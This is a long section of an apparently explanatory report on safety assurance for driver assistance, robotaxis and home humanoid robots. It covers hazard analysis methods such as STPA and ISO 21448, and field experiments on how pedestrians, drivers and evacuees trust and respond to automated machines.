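### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control builds on the same hardware, but its safety benefit is much clearer. It compares the direction the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. If the car begins to slide, the system brakes individual wheels to turn the car back toward that direction. It can do this even if the driver does nothing.

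Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, found that the system cut fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, by 38% in cars and 56% in pickups, SUVs and vans. The largest effect was on rollovers. Cars without the system had about 25 fatal rollovers for every 100 fatal crashes in the comparison group, and cars with it had about 10, a 60% reduction. Earlier estimates had relied heavily on luxury models, but the benefit remained large when Kahane included cheaper ones. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the system saved 1,949 lives in 2015.

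These figures come from real crashes, so they include the effect of any extra risks that drivers took because they had the system. If drivers did take more risks, this offset only part of a very large benefit.

### When people adapt

Whether people notice a device probably affects how much they rely on it. Antilock brakes make a noise and shake the pedal, and dealers advertised them. With stability control, as Kahane notes, drivers often don't know it has intervened, so they can hardly rely on it.

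The other is whether drivers gain by changing their behavior. A driver who follows more closely or goes faster may arrive sooner that same day. The safety given up is nearly impossible to notice. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of a crash that would happen once in 150 years instead of once in 100. Drivers can also gain by making more trips. Evans heard some say that they would not have gone out at all without antilock brakes. If they make extra trips in bad weather and crash no more often overall, they benefit in a way that crash counts don't measure.

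Together these two conditions fit the studies fairly well. The signs of adaptation came from drivers who had just heard about the brakes and practised with them, and from taxi drivers, who drive all day and profit from saving time. The Ohio commuters had less to gain and little chance to learn about the brakes. In twelve driver-months, Mazzae and colleagues found that the antilock system activated only 17 times, mostly over bumps and rough surfaces, and just one activation looked like an attempt to avoid a collision.

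The contrast with stability control is weaker evidence than it seems, because noticeability isn't the only difference between the two devices. Antilock brakes help only if the driver presses the pedal hard and keeps it down. In a NHTSA track test on dry pavement, a foam car suddenly appeared in front of drivers, and 69% didn't brake hard enough to trigger the system or lock the wheels. Stability control doesn't require the driver to brake this way, so it might have saved more lives even if drivers had adapted to both devices equally.

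### Smiley's sequence of tests

In Issues in Science and Technology, Smiley proposes studying how people respond to a new device in three stages before anyone predicts its benefit. Researchers begin with a simple mock-up to learn what people think the device does. Someone might expect adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to stop for a stationary queue, but the versions of that time would not. Next, drivers use the device in a simulator, where researchers can measure their speed, following distance and glances away from the road, and change the design. Finally, people drive with it on real roads long enough to adapt, and researchers look for changes such as more phone use, or more night driving by older people who have a night-vision aid.

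Smiley illustrates what a simulator can reveal with a 1997 study of collision warnings. One design pushed back against the accelerator when the driver was less than four seconds from hitting the car in front, and drivers spent less time following dangerously closely. The researchers then added a second trigger, for any gap shorter than one second. People using this version, which should have been safer, drove faster and spent more time close behind the car ahead, perhaps because they found two rules harder to follow than one.

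For antilock brakes, a mock-up would probably have revealed the worst misunderstandings. In a Quebec survey that Smiley cites, 47% of drivers thought the brakes improved braking on dry surfaces. A simulator might have shown people lifting their foot off the brake when the pedal shook. The road trial is the difficult stage, since NHTSA ran something close to it with twelve drivers and learned little about small changes. A trial that measured crashes would need roughly 50,000 cars with antilock brakes and 50,000 without, followed for a year, to have a four in five chance of detecting a 6% drop in claims from a rate of 8 per 100 cars a year. A road trial of practical size can show how people's behaviour changes, but the makers would still have to estimate the effect on the number of injuries.

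### Products without a driver

These findings apply most directly to partially automated cars, which still have a driver who can speed up or look away. A robotaxi's software does not start driving less cautiously because its brakes are good. The company may take more risk once its cars have a good record, for example by sending them out in heavier rain, but a regulator can ask it to justify that deliberate decision.

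The people who might adapt without anyone planning it are mostly outside the vehicle. Pedestrians have the motive described in the crossing game, and they get far more practice than the Ohio commuters did, because someone who lives on a busy robotaxi route can make a car stop every day. They are therefore probably more likely to adapt than the commuters were, but a maker can't use the brake studies to predict how large the effect will be. The rear-end collisions are a more direct warning, because any automated vehicle that brakes sooner or harder than the driver behind can manage could have the same problem, even if nobody changes their habits.

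The research methods are also hard to reuse. Kahane and Dang could compare almost identical cars with and without antilock brakes, and they could pool thirteen years of crashes because the brakes changed slowly. A robotaxi has no almost identical human-driven counterpart making the same trips, and its software may change several times a year. The Munich method looks more promising. A city could admit robotaxis to some randomly chosen districts and compare how people cross the road there and elsewhere, although pedestrians who learned a habit in one district would carry it into others.

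## Hazard analysis: searching for dangers before anything is tested

Antilock brakes let a driver steer while braking hard, so a driver who panics can steer off the road even when every part of the car is working as intended. An engineer could have found this danger on paper by asking what a frightened driver would do with the steering. Hazard analysis is a systematic way of asking such questions, so that finding a danger depends less on who happens to think of it.

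### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The older methods look for failures. Analysts list the parts, ask how each could fail and work out what would follow, or they start from an accident and trace back the failures that could combine to cause it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that this suits older electromechanical machines but misses accidents in which nothing failed. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them during the crossing and they had to be towed off. An engineer who inspected the device or the ferry separately would have found nothing wrong.

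Leveson and Thomas teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a problem of control. People and computers give commands, get information about the effects and decide what to do next. An accident can happen when a command is wrong for the situation, even if everyone and everything is working normally. A person can have the same place in an STPA diagram as a computer, so analysts can study a parent and a motor controller together.

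### A robot with a hot pan

In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a two-legged home robot that weighs about 30 kilograms. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that owners can book a remote operator to guide it through chores it has not learned. Suppose a robot like this is carrying a pan of hot oil from the hob to the worktop while a four-year-old plays on the kitchen floor. A parent is in the next room, and an operator is available.

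Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, in this case a burn, a crushing injury and a fire. They then list the hazards that could lead to them. VTT, a Finnish research institute, defines a hazard as a state of the system that designers can eliminate or control. Examples are hot oil above a child, a robot losing its balance within reach of someone, and a hot pan where a child can pull it down. A child running through the kitchen is not a hazard under this definition, because no designer can prevent it.

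The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The parent gives the robot chores and tells the child where to play. The operator can take over the robot's body and see through its cameras. The robot's own controller drives the motors and receives readings from the joints and cameras. The diagram also needs an arrow from the child to the robot, because a robot that obeys spoken instructions may obey a child's, even if the makers don't intend it to. The makers might leave the child out because the child has no job to do.

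The analysts then take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The controller doesn't stop the robot when the child runs across its path |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The controller stops the robot in mid-stride, and it topples |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator opens the robot's hand before the pan is over the worktop |
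| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The parent stops watching the child as soon as the operator connects |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. Thomas (2024) explains in *STPA Introduction* that every controller acts on a picture of the thing it controls. A person's picture is a belief, and a computer's is a stored estimate. Many accidents start when that picture is wrong. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and shook, and its sensors registered the shaking as a touchdown. The software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In the kitchen, the pan might block the robot's view of the floor, so that the robot still estimates that the child is by the window after the child has moved.

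### Why cutting the power is not safe

The obvious precaution, an emergency stop, could make a two-legged robot fall, because the robot needs power to stay upright. On a factory arm bolted to the floor, the stop cuts the power and locks the joints, and the arm stays where it is. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering body IEEE, advises designers to assume that a humanoid with locked joints is unstable. *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project page from the German university RPTU, compares such a robot to a standing pendulum.

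The humanoid robot NEO is about 1.68 metres tall and sometimes falls over, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025). A rigid pole of that height, released five degrees from vertical, hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at roughly 7 metres a second. A robot with a soft body and folding joints would probably land more gently, but if it were carrying hot oil, the oil could still burn someone. A remote operator watching a video feed could do very little in 1.2 seconds.

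Prather and Keller sketch five levels of response to an emergency stop or a fault. At the lowest level, the robot loses all power and collapses. At the second, brakes absorb its movement, though it may still topple. At the third, the robot curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it, which in this case would spill the oil. At the fourth, it looks around and moves to a safe state, perhaps by putting the pan at the back of the worktop and then crouching. It needs reserve power to do this in case the main supply has gone. At the highest level, the robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby, for instance by keeping to poses from which it would fall away from them. This is much harder to guarantee when the robot is holding a pan, because the designers have to work out where both the robot and the oil would land.

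Stopping whenever somebody comes close, as wheeled warehouse robots do, doesn't fully solve the problem either. An engineer quoted in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that a humanoid is useful because it touches things. A robot that must not approach people will keep holding the hot pan if the child is standing next to the worktop.

ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for self-balancing robots, but its draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and leaves out household robots.

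### Dangers that involve the child, the parent and the operator

An analysis of the robot alone would probably include falls, dropped pans and cameras that miss a child. Other dangers appear only when the diagram includes the people. The parent may see that an operator has connected and assume that an adult is now watching the kitchen. The operator, who is concentrating on the pan, may assume that the parent is keeping the child away. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave nobody watching the child. A clear message that the operator is not minding the child might correct the parent's mistake, but better cameras on the robot wouldn't. Alternatively, the robot could refuse to lift the pan until the parent confirms that the child has left the room.

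Now suppose that the child hugs the robot's leg. A four-year-old weighs around 16 kilograms, more than half as much as the robot, and all of that weight is suddenly on one side. The parent looks in and shouts "Stop!" at the child, but the robot obeys too and freezes with one foot off the floor. The operator takes control at that moment but cannot see what is below the pan. The child, the parent and the robot's obedience together cause the fall, so analysts who studied any one of them separately would probably miss it.

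After a few weeks the child may also discover that the robot freezes when somebody runs at it, and make a game of it, as the schoolchildren did with the delivery robot. Analysts who know children could predict this, but not whether it would happen in one home in five or one in five hundred, which makes a big difference to what the makers should do.

### Known and unknown situations

The car industry has a standard for dangers that arise when nothing has failed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from shortcomings in what a system is meant to do or how well it does it. This is close to the design mismatch described in earlier sections. The shortcoming can lie in the specification, if the makers never considered that a child might cling to the robot, or in performance, if the pan blocks the cameras' view. A triggering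 condition is an event or circumstance that exposes the shortcoming, such as the child's hug.

Although the standard does not apply to home robots, Prather and Keller conclude that humanoids need the same sort of analysis. ISO 21448 sorts situations into four areas, which would look like this for the kitchen:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the robot carries a cold pan across an empty kitchen | Area 2: the child hugs the robot's leg while it carries hot oil |
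| Unknown | Area 4: something unforeseen happens, and the robot copes | Area 3: something unforeseen happens, and the robot endangers somebody |

The examples in the bottom row have to be vague, because a situation that anyone can describe is already known. Engineers make Area 2 safer by changing the design or restricting its use. To shrink Area 3, they have to discover the situations in it, so the standard also covers testing and, since the 2022 edition, monitoring after release. The consultancy page *What Is ISO 21448?*, from Validas, explains that when an unknown situation comes to light, the makers have to update the cars to handle it. Nobody can count the situations in Area 3 by analysis alone, though trial operation gives some basis for an estimate.

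### Foreseeable misuse

ISO 21448 requires analysts to consider foreseeable misuse by users and by other people on the road. Its examples include a driver who stops paying attention in a Level 2 car and one who thinks a function is on when it is off. The standard also covers remote assistance that can lead to danger. The 2019 edition, since withdrawn (ISO, 2019), distinguished two ways in which misuse matters. It can trigger dangerous behaviour directly, as when the child's hug makes the robot fall. It can also combine with dangerous behaviour that has another cause, as when the robot drops the pan after a parent has left the room and nobody is there to pull the child away.

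How far designers have to go is less clear. *Design to fail?* (Schaub and Badke-Schaub, 2024) states that foreseeable errors under the EU's Machinery Directive include those caused by distraction, fatigue, routine or lack of understanding. Routine is probably the most important of these in a home. A parent who has sent the child out of the kitchen for the first fifty pans may then stop doing so. Schaub and Badke-Schaub describe foreseeable errors as ones that an average user might make, but that is a poor guide to the behaviour of a four-year-old, who isn't really a user.

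ISO 21448 excludes abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A hug is plainly not abuse. The schoolchildren who stop a delivery robot for fun are harder to classify, because they act deliberately but only stand on the pavement, as any pedestrian may. If analysts classed this as abuse, they could leave out one of the most predictable kinds of behaviour.

Practical advice on analysing people is also incomplete. *Human/machine interactions*, guidance on assuring autonomous systems from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets the objective of identifying deviations that arise between people and machines, but its entry on how to do this reads "To be determined".

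### How much analysts miss

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it. Such a comparison also shows only that one list is longer than another, and both lists could omit the same danger.

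STPA plausibly finds dangers that failure-based methods miss. Slides from INCOSE, a systems engineering society, distinguish harmless failures, dangers that involve no failure, and dangers that involve one. Methods that start from a broken part have no obvious way to find dangers that involve no failure. The slides don't measure how large each group is.

A more informative test is to have two teams analyse the same robot separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 dangers and the second finds 30, including 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If the second team is equally good at finding everything else, its 30 dangers are 60% of the total, so there are about 50. Together the teams found 46, which leaves about 4 that both missed. Less agreement between the lists would suggest that more dangers remain unfound. Close agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the estimate assumes that the teams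 miss dangers independently. If nobody on either team has ever lived with a small child, both will miss the same dangers, and the calculation will make their lists look more complete than they are.

Analysts can check one kind of completeness without a second team. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for describing causes, partly because beginners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. The table of unsafe commands allows a similar check. If the diagram has five commands and each can be unsafe in four ways, a reviewer can confirm that the team has considered all twenty combinations. But if the team never drew the arrow from the child to the robot, the reviewer will find no gaps even though the child's commands are missing.

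### Newer methods

Widening the definition of a loss can reveal more hazards. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to harms such as anxiety, confusion and loss of trust. Three engineers tried the method on a Level 3 car's monitor, which switches off automated driving and alerts the driver if the car goes too fast or steers too sharply. Across three situations, they identified 9 psychological hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, such as switching off the automation without warning. They also noted that the driver might get no explanation afterwards. These hazards can become physical ones, because a startled driver has to take over a car that has just exceeded a limit.

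The same engineers had already carried out the project's physical safety analysis, which suggests that the same people can find new dangers when asked a new question. There is otherwise little evidence for the method. Its designers met the engineers regularly, revised the instructions as they went and judged the result from completed worksheets and the engineers' opinions. They didn't measure anyone's stress or trust, and they couldn't compare findings between teams because only one took part. The car's test roads had no traffic or pedestrians, so the trial doesn't show how well the method would work where there are bystanders.

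The method also grades each risk by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. A brief rise in heart rate is never graded above the second-lowest of four grades, however often it happens, while lasting anxiety can reach the highest. The engineers needed clearer guidance on judging exposure and control, so two teams might well grade the same risk differently.

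The method in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) is meant to help analysts find scenarios they would not expect. Analysts take each interaction they have already described and alter it. They can reverse its direction, turn help into hindrance, or turn mild influence into full control. Al-Shareefy and colleagues cite a delivery robot in Los Angeles that drove through a crime scene after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. A designer who had only considered people obstructing the robot could have foreseen this by asking what would happen if they helped it.

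In the kitchen, the makers would surely have planned for the robot to give way to the child. If that interaction is reversed, the child gives way to the robot and backs into the hot hob, a real danger that is easy to overlook. But the method also yields many odd suggestions, so somebody with good judgement has to sort through them. For example, Al-Shareefy and colleagues reverse an interaction so that an aircraft influences the weather, which makes sense only after they reinterpret it as corrupted weather data. And although the paper's title mentions a "black swan", the method starts from interactions that somebody has already thought of.

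### Limiting harm without knowing the cause

The main objection to hazard analysis is that a list cannot include what nobody imagined. Engineers can reply that they don't need to know every cause if they can limit the consequences. A robot might fall because of a toy, a wet tile or a cause nobody foresaw, but if it is 1.68 metres tall and topples on the spot, it can't land on a person three metres away. Prather and Keller describe, as an illustration, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, shaped to allow for its movement. When somebody enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the floor and takes up a pose from which it would fall away from that person.

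This answer works well for physical limits because it replaces an endless list of causes with a few quantities, such as height, weight, speed and temperature. But each limit still depends on assumptions. The zone is almost 3.4 metres across, which is most of many kitchens, so the robot would stand still whenever the child was in the room. A parent trying to cook dinner would soon look for a way to override the limit. The robot also has to detect the child, and could fail to for a reason nobody foresaw. A lid that locks onto the pan is more dependable because it works without detecting anything. The makers could also bar the robot from carrying hot pans, but then the parent would have to carry them past a 30-kilogram robot standing in the kitchen.

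Limiting a machine's weight and speed can't prevent harm that it causes without touching anyone. Even if the delivery robot had been too light and slow to injure anyone it hit, the wheelchair user would still have gone into the road to get past it, among cars whose weight and speed the robot's makers couldn't control.

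## Experiments that put people in front of the product

A hazard analyst can predict that a child will make a game of running at a home robot, but not how often. Experiments can help estimate this, because researchers put people in front of the product, or something like it, and count what they do. The reliability of the count depends a good deal on how many people they test.

### The chance of seeing a behaviour at all

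Suppose that a share p of people would do something that matters, such as stepping in front of a moving robot, and that researchers test n people picked at random. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People tested | Behaviour shown by 1 in 10 | By 1 in 100 | By 1 in 1,000 |
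|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 33 | 97% | 28% | 3% |
| 67 | Over 99.9% | 49% | 6% |
| 520 | Practically certain | 99.5% | 41% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, researchers need to test 29 people if one person in ten behaves that way, 299 if one in a hundred does, and nearly 3,000 if one in a thousand does. Rare behaviour still matters because a fleet encounters so many people. If 3,000 robotaxis each pass 200 pedestrians a day, something that happens in one encounter in 1,000 happens 600 times a day.

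Makers can learn much more from an experiment by choosing who takes part. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, 15 random passers-by will probably include none, and the makers of the delivery robot won't see anyone detour into the road to get around it. If they invite one wheelchair user to meet the robot on a 140-centimetre pavement, they will see the problem within minutes. A good hazard analysis improves the experiment by helping them think of whom to invite.

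The formula also assumes that the behaviour can occur during the test. The schoolchildren only began stopping the robot for fun after months. On the first day p was zero, so a test that day would not have revealed the behaviour, whether it had 15 participants or 3,000.

### A car with a hidden driver

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied how pedestrians treat a car with nobody at the wheel by disguising the driver as a car seat. The driver wore a shell of wire mesh and papier-mâché under a seat cover, looked out through black fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car had mock sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". On the Stanford campus, a coordinator radioed the driver when somebody was approaching a crossing, so that the car would arrive at the same time.

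Cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at the crossing and 18 at a roundabout popular with cyclists. Of the 30 who gave interviews, 24 had noticed that no driver was visible and 26 believed the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone crossed in front of it as usual. Two people clearly avoided it by walking around it, both on a day when the driver approached faster and, after stopping, moved forward again as people were about to cross.

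Two out of 67 is 3%, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 0.4% to 10%. The denominator should also be smaller than 67, because only people who met the car on the day it drove jerkily had that reason to avoid it.

Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers can expect most pedestrians to behave normally, and may not need a robotic face or special lights to replace a driver's glance. The researchers didn't film people meeting the same car with a visible driver, so "normally" rests on the judgement of those who watched the recordings. The car's novelty may also have made people more tolerant. People took photographs of it and posted about it, and one pedestrian who disliked the way it crept forward said a human driver would have annoyed them more, because an autonomous car was such an interesting idea. Pedestrians would probably be less patient after meeting such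 cars many times.

In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues used the method on 130 people in the Netherlands and compared the disguised car with an ordinary one. Pedestrians in groups looked at the apparently driverless car for longer than lone pedestrians did, but at the ordinary car for less time. A designer who tested only one person at a time would miss this difference.

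In a larger British study, *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) filmed 520 people. They fitted the car with a display showing a human face, a car symbol or an abstract pattern, and also drove it without a display. The face drew the most glances and the highest ratings. Yet many of the 64 people who answered a survey said they still used the car's movement to decide when to cross. A maker should therefore not assume that people will obey a display when the car's movement seems to contradict it.

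Large and colleagues also mention earlier field studies in which people were aggressive towards the car or played with it to test its sensors. This resembles what the crossing game predicts and what the schoolchildren did with the delivery robot. They note that most virtual-reality experiments put one pedestrian in front of one approaching car, which leaves little opportunity to show off to friends.

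Instructions can also remove the opportunity for risky behavior. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of displays on automated cars, the introduction for pedestrians includes the sentence "One of the vehicles will stop to let you cross the street." This is harmless in a comparison of displays, but it would spoil a test of whether people step out in front of a car that might not stop.

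### Runners and a virtual car

Researchers can safely expose people to a car that doesn't stop by making the car virtual. The University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) describes an experiment with KAIST, a South Korean university, in which 24 people wore headsets outdoors that added a virtual street and a life-size automated car to their view. They walked or ran towards a junction as the car approached, and it stopped for them only some of the time.

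Runners collided with the virtual car three times, and walkers never did. In two of the collisions, the runner saw a red light on the car and went ahead anyway, misjudging its speed.

Three collisions are so few that, if running made no difference and people made equal numbers of crossings at each pace, all three would still happen to runners one time in eight. But the finding is more believable than that suggests, because runners have a good reason not to wait. Slowing down and speeding up again takes effort, as one of the researchers, himself a runner, points out. In the crossing game, this increases the gain from not waiting, so a runner should accept a higher chance that the car won't yield. The runners may have been bolder than usual because the car could not hurt them, but the walkers were equally safe and still kept clear of it.

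The experiment also tested two sets of lights. Everybody understood a ring that turned red or green. A cyan strip, whose animation showed whether the car was slowing or speeding up, helped walkers, but runners didn't have time to work it out. A maker who had tested the strip only on walkers would have approved it. The researchers found this design mismatch by changing the participants' pace, and they didn't need a large sample.

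### Twenty minutes among robotaxis

*The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used real cars in Guangzhou. Thirty-three local people went to a 15-metre zebra crossing with no traffic lights, on a road where robotaxis were already carrying passengers. The company Pony AI sent an extra car to drive past repeatedly, with a safety driver who never needed to intervene. For 20 minutes, each participant crossed as often as seemed safe, among the robotaxis and ordinary traffic.

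Participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in automated cars before and after spending 20 minutes among cars that always yielded, and their trust rose. The experience seems to have lowered their estimate of the chance that a car won't yield, which supports one step in the crossing game.

The experiment is less helpful for testing the next step in the theory, that people who trust the cars cross more boldly. A drone filmed everyone's path, but Chang and colleagues report trust and not whether people accepted smaller gaps at the end than at the start. They had also told participants to cross as many times as possible, which makes it hard to study when people choose to cross. And they had no comparison group that spent 20 minutes crossing among human drivers only, who might also have become more relaxed.

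People who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more than others did. Chang and colleagues suggest that the cars earned this trust by responding safely to these people's errors. If so, their trust should have risen more than other people's during the 20 minutes, but the analysis found no significant sign that it did. Careless pedestrians may instead have trusted the cars more from the start. Either explanation is unwelcome for a maker, because the people most inclined to rely on the car are also the most likely to step out without checking that it has room to stop.

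### Following a robot through smoke

Users can trust a product that has just failed in front of them, as an experiment at Georgia Tech showed. The experiment, described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), had 42 volunteers, mostly students, follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. They did not know that a hidden researcher was steering it. For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice, while for others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

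While the volunteers were reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives figures for all 42 volunteers. Of the 29 who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood beside it, and all 13 who had seen no failure followed it. In a real fire, standing beside the robot could be as bad as following it.

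The small sample hardly matters here. If only half of all people would follow a robot that had just failed, the chance that 13 out of 13 would do so is one in 8,192. A small experiment can show that a behaviour is common, but not that it never happens.

The researchers had expected the opposite because of their own earlier experiments on screen. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two experiments, with 106 and 129 people recruited online, in which participants chose whether a robot should guide them through a virtual maze. After the robot guided them badly, self-reported trust dropped by 53%, and most people who had lost trust turned down its help in the next maze.

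*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people rely on a robot more when they feel in danger. That may be part of the explanation, but some of the Georgia Tech volunteers told the researchers they hadn't felt in immediate danger, and several thought the smoke was part of the experiment. Wagner and colleagues offer another explanation that seems at least as good. Many volunteers looked at the robot and never noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. In the online maze, the software made the choice explicit by asking people whether they wanted the robot's help.

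Tests on a screen sometimes give similar results to tests in person. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a test of whether people could understand a robot's directions. The results were much the same with a virtual robot, a video of a real one and a robot in the room. *How much do you Trust your Self-Driving Car?* compared online and in-person versions of a driving task and found similar trends in people's decisions, though the car was simulated in both. A maker can probably use a screen to check whether people understand a signal, but it is a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

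Later work supports part of the Georgia Tech result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) exposed 112 unsuspecting people to a smoke alarm in a real building, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. The paper does not describe any earlier mistake by the robot, so it supports the finding that people follow a robot during an alarm, but not the more surprising finding that they follow one they have just seen fail. Wagner worked on both experiments, so the later one is not an independent check.

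Other people's behaviour may matter more than the robot's record. Wagner also reports a virtual evacuation in which a robot offered to lead people to an exit:

| What people had seen | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% |
| Robot's earlier mistake | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% |

These figures come from an on-screen experiment, so they may be too low for a real corridor. They still suggest that the smoke experiment overstates how many people would follow a faulty robot out of a busy building. In another simulated emergency with a crowd, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot that explained itself, even when the explanation contained no useful information. A maker who adds explanations to help users judge the robot may only make it more persuasive.

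People also comply with robots outside emergencies. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot outside a locked dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the fifteen people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in. These people were residents going about their day, not volunteers, so the result applies fairly directly to any company whose delivery robots need somebody to open a door.

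### Supervisors who have to notice for themselves

Bainbridge held that people cannot keep an effective watch on a machine that rarely errs, but many experiments give drivers an easier task. A simulated car drives itself, an alert prompts the person to take over, and researchers time the response. In a typical experiment, reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers received instructions to take over in nine situations, which combined three levels of traffic with three non-driving activities. This test suits a Level 3 car, but the supervisor of a Level 2 car may get no alert.

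Even with an alert, drivers vary widely in how long they need to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who were in no hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in 1.9 seconds and nearly 750 metres in 25.7. A designer who plans for the average driver therefore overlooks the people most likely to crash.

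Trust seems to affect supervisors much as Bainbridge would expect. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. Outside the laboratory, the safety driver of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, was similarly looking away from the road before the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The simulator study can't show how inattention develops, since people who trust the car on the first day may differ from those who come to trust it by the twentieth week. The paper recommends following drivers over time.

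Wang and Zhou observed drivers supervising driver assistance on real roads instead of running an experiment. They collected 16,446 video clips of the assistance switching off, from 364 drivers, and examined the 6,206 in which the driver was not just turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 2,031 of these, the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. They measured danger by how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the shortest such time was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

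The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse. When a car gains on another at a steady rate, the time to collision falls by one second every second until somebody brakes hard enough, and the brakes need a moment to take effect. In cases with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the approaches were still unresolved after five seconds. Makers who rely on a supervisor therefore have to allow time for the person to notice and react, and for the intervention to take effect.

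Wang and Zhou reviewed clips of 749 of the more dangerous cases and found that in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of those 323, the car's recorded data omitted that vehicle, picked it up late or disagreed with the video. The drivers seem to have caught errors that the car missed, which is encouraging about supervisors, but the recordings aren't enough to identify which part of the system was at fault.

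But every clip shows a moment when the assistance switched off. Errors that supervisors overlooked without consequence don't appear, so the clips can't be used to estimate what share of errors supervisors miss. Many of the recordings also came from people who had chosen to install openpilot, an add-on driving system. They probably know more about automation than people whose new cars came with it.

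Observation over months could show how attention changes. Wang and Zhou describe an American project, MIT-AVT, that recorded 122 people over 511,000 miles in partially automated cars. That is an average of about 4,200 miles each, enough to compare a driver's glances in the first weeks with later ones. Researchers have already used the recordings to study where drivers look.

### Danger, surprise and time

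Ethics boards won't let researchers put participants in real danger, and participants know this, as some walkers in Soni and Fox's slow-motion crossing game showed. The Guangzhou experiment took place in real traffic, but its cars put safety first and its participants knew they were in a study. The hidden-driver studies came closest to ordinary life, but the pedestrians had not consented to take part, and on one day at Stanford the car moved towards them as they were about to cross.

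Surprise makes people behave more naturally, but it works only once. Wagner warns that word of a fake emergency spreads quickly around a university, so researchers have to finish within a few days. They also cannot surprise the same person again a month later to see what has changed. Makers can therefore learn a lot about first encounters from these experiments, but almost nothing about behavioural adaptation.

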